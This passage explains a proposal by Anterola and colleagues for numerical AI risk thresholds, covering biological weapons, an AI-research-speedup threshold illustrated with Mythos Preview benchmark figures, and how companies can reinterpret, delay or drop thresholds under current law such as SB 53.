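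Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. AI companies describe the danger in similar words, but no existing test covers every stage of an attack, is still hard enough for the best models and has been checked across the field. Researchers also have almost no past attacks to check their estimates against. The paper specifies what experts would have to measure first, mainly how much AI helps with the physical and practical stages where most attempts would fail.

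The third threshold is for AI that speeds up AI research, which could shorten the time available for every other precaution. Under the proposal, a company crosses it if AI speeds up progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. The figures are meant to fit the companies' own promises. OpenAI's threshold involves progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's involves progress at twice the normal rate, which the proposal takes to mean over a year. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months of progress, a gain of 12 months, and twice the normal rate for a year gains the same amount.

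They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and use Mythos Preview as an example:

- Anthropic's models had gained about 16.4 points a year during the earlier period.
- Mythos Preview scored 161, which was 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days before. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year.
- Dividing 43.6 by 16.4 gives 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold of five. It would have needed a score of about 175.

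The rule has a serious gap because a company's progress could continue at 2.7 times the normal rate for a whole year without ever crossing the threshold. The company would gain about 20 months on the trend, far more than the 12 months that triggers the rule. Adding Anthropic's test of twice the normal rate for a year would close the gap. The rule also applies only after the faster progress has happened. And because it uses release dates, a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower.

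If-then commitments also fail when the sign that triggers them is vague. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to a model that could "significantly help" experts make weapons far worse than past catastrophes. In April 2026 the company conceded that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help if the wording was taken literally. It argued that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but a threshold does not bind a company that can decide what the threshold meant after testing the model.

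Companies can also put off setting a threshold or drop it. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed hacking as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold for later. The next major version, in February 2026, removed the category without setting a threshold, two months before Mythos Preview. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, since tests go out of date and some early fears turn out to be wrong. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such reasons from commercial pressure, especially when a rival has just released a stronger model.

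The law does not yet stop a company from weakening a safety threshold after seeing a test result. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a common standard, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Legislators could set a minimum that no framework may fall below, or require an outside body to approve any weaker threshold before the company tests its next model. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but not in response to a result it had just seen.
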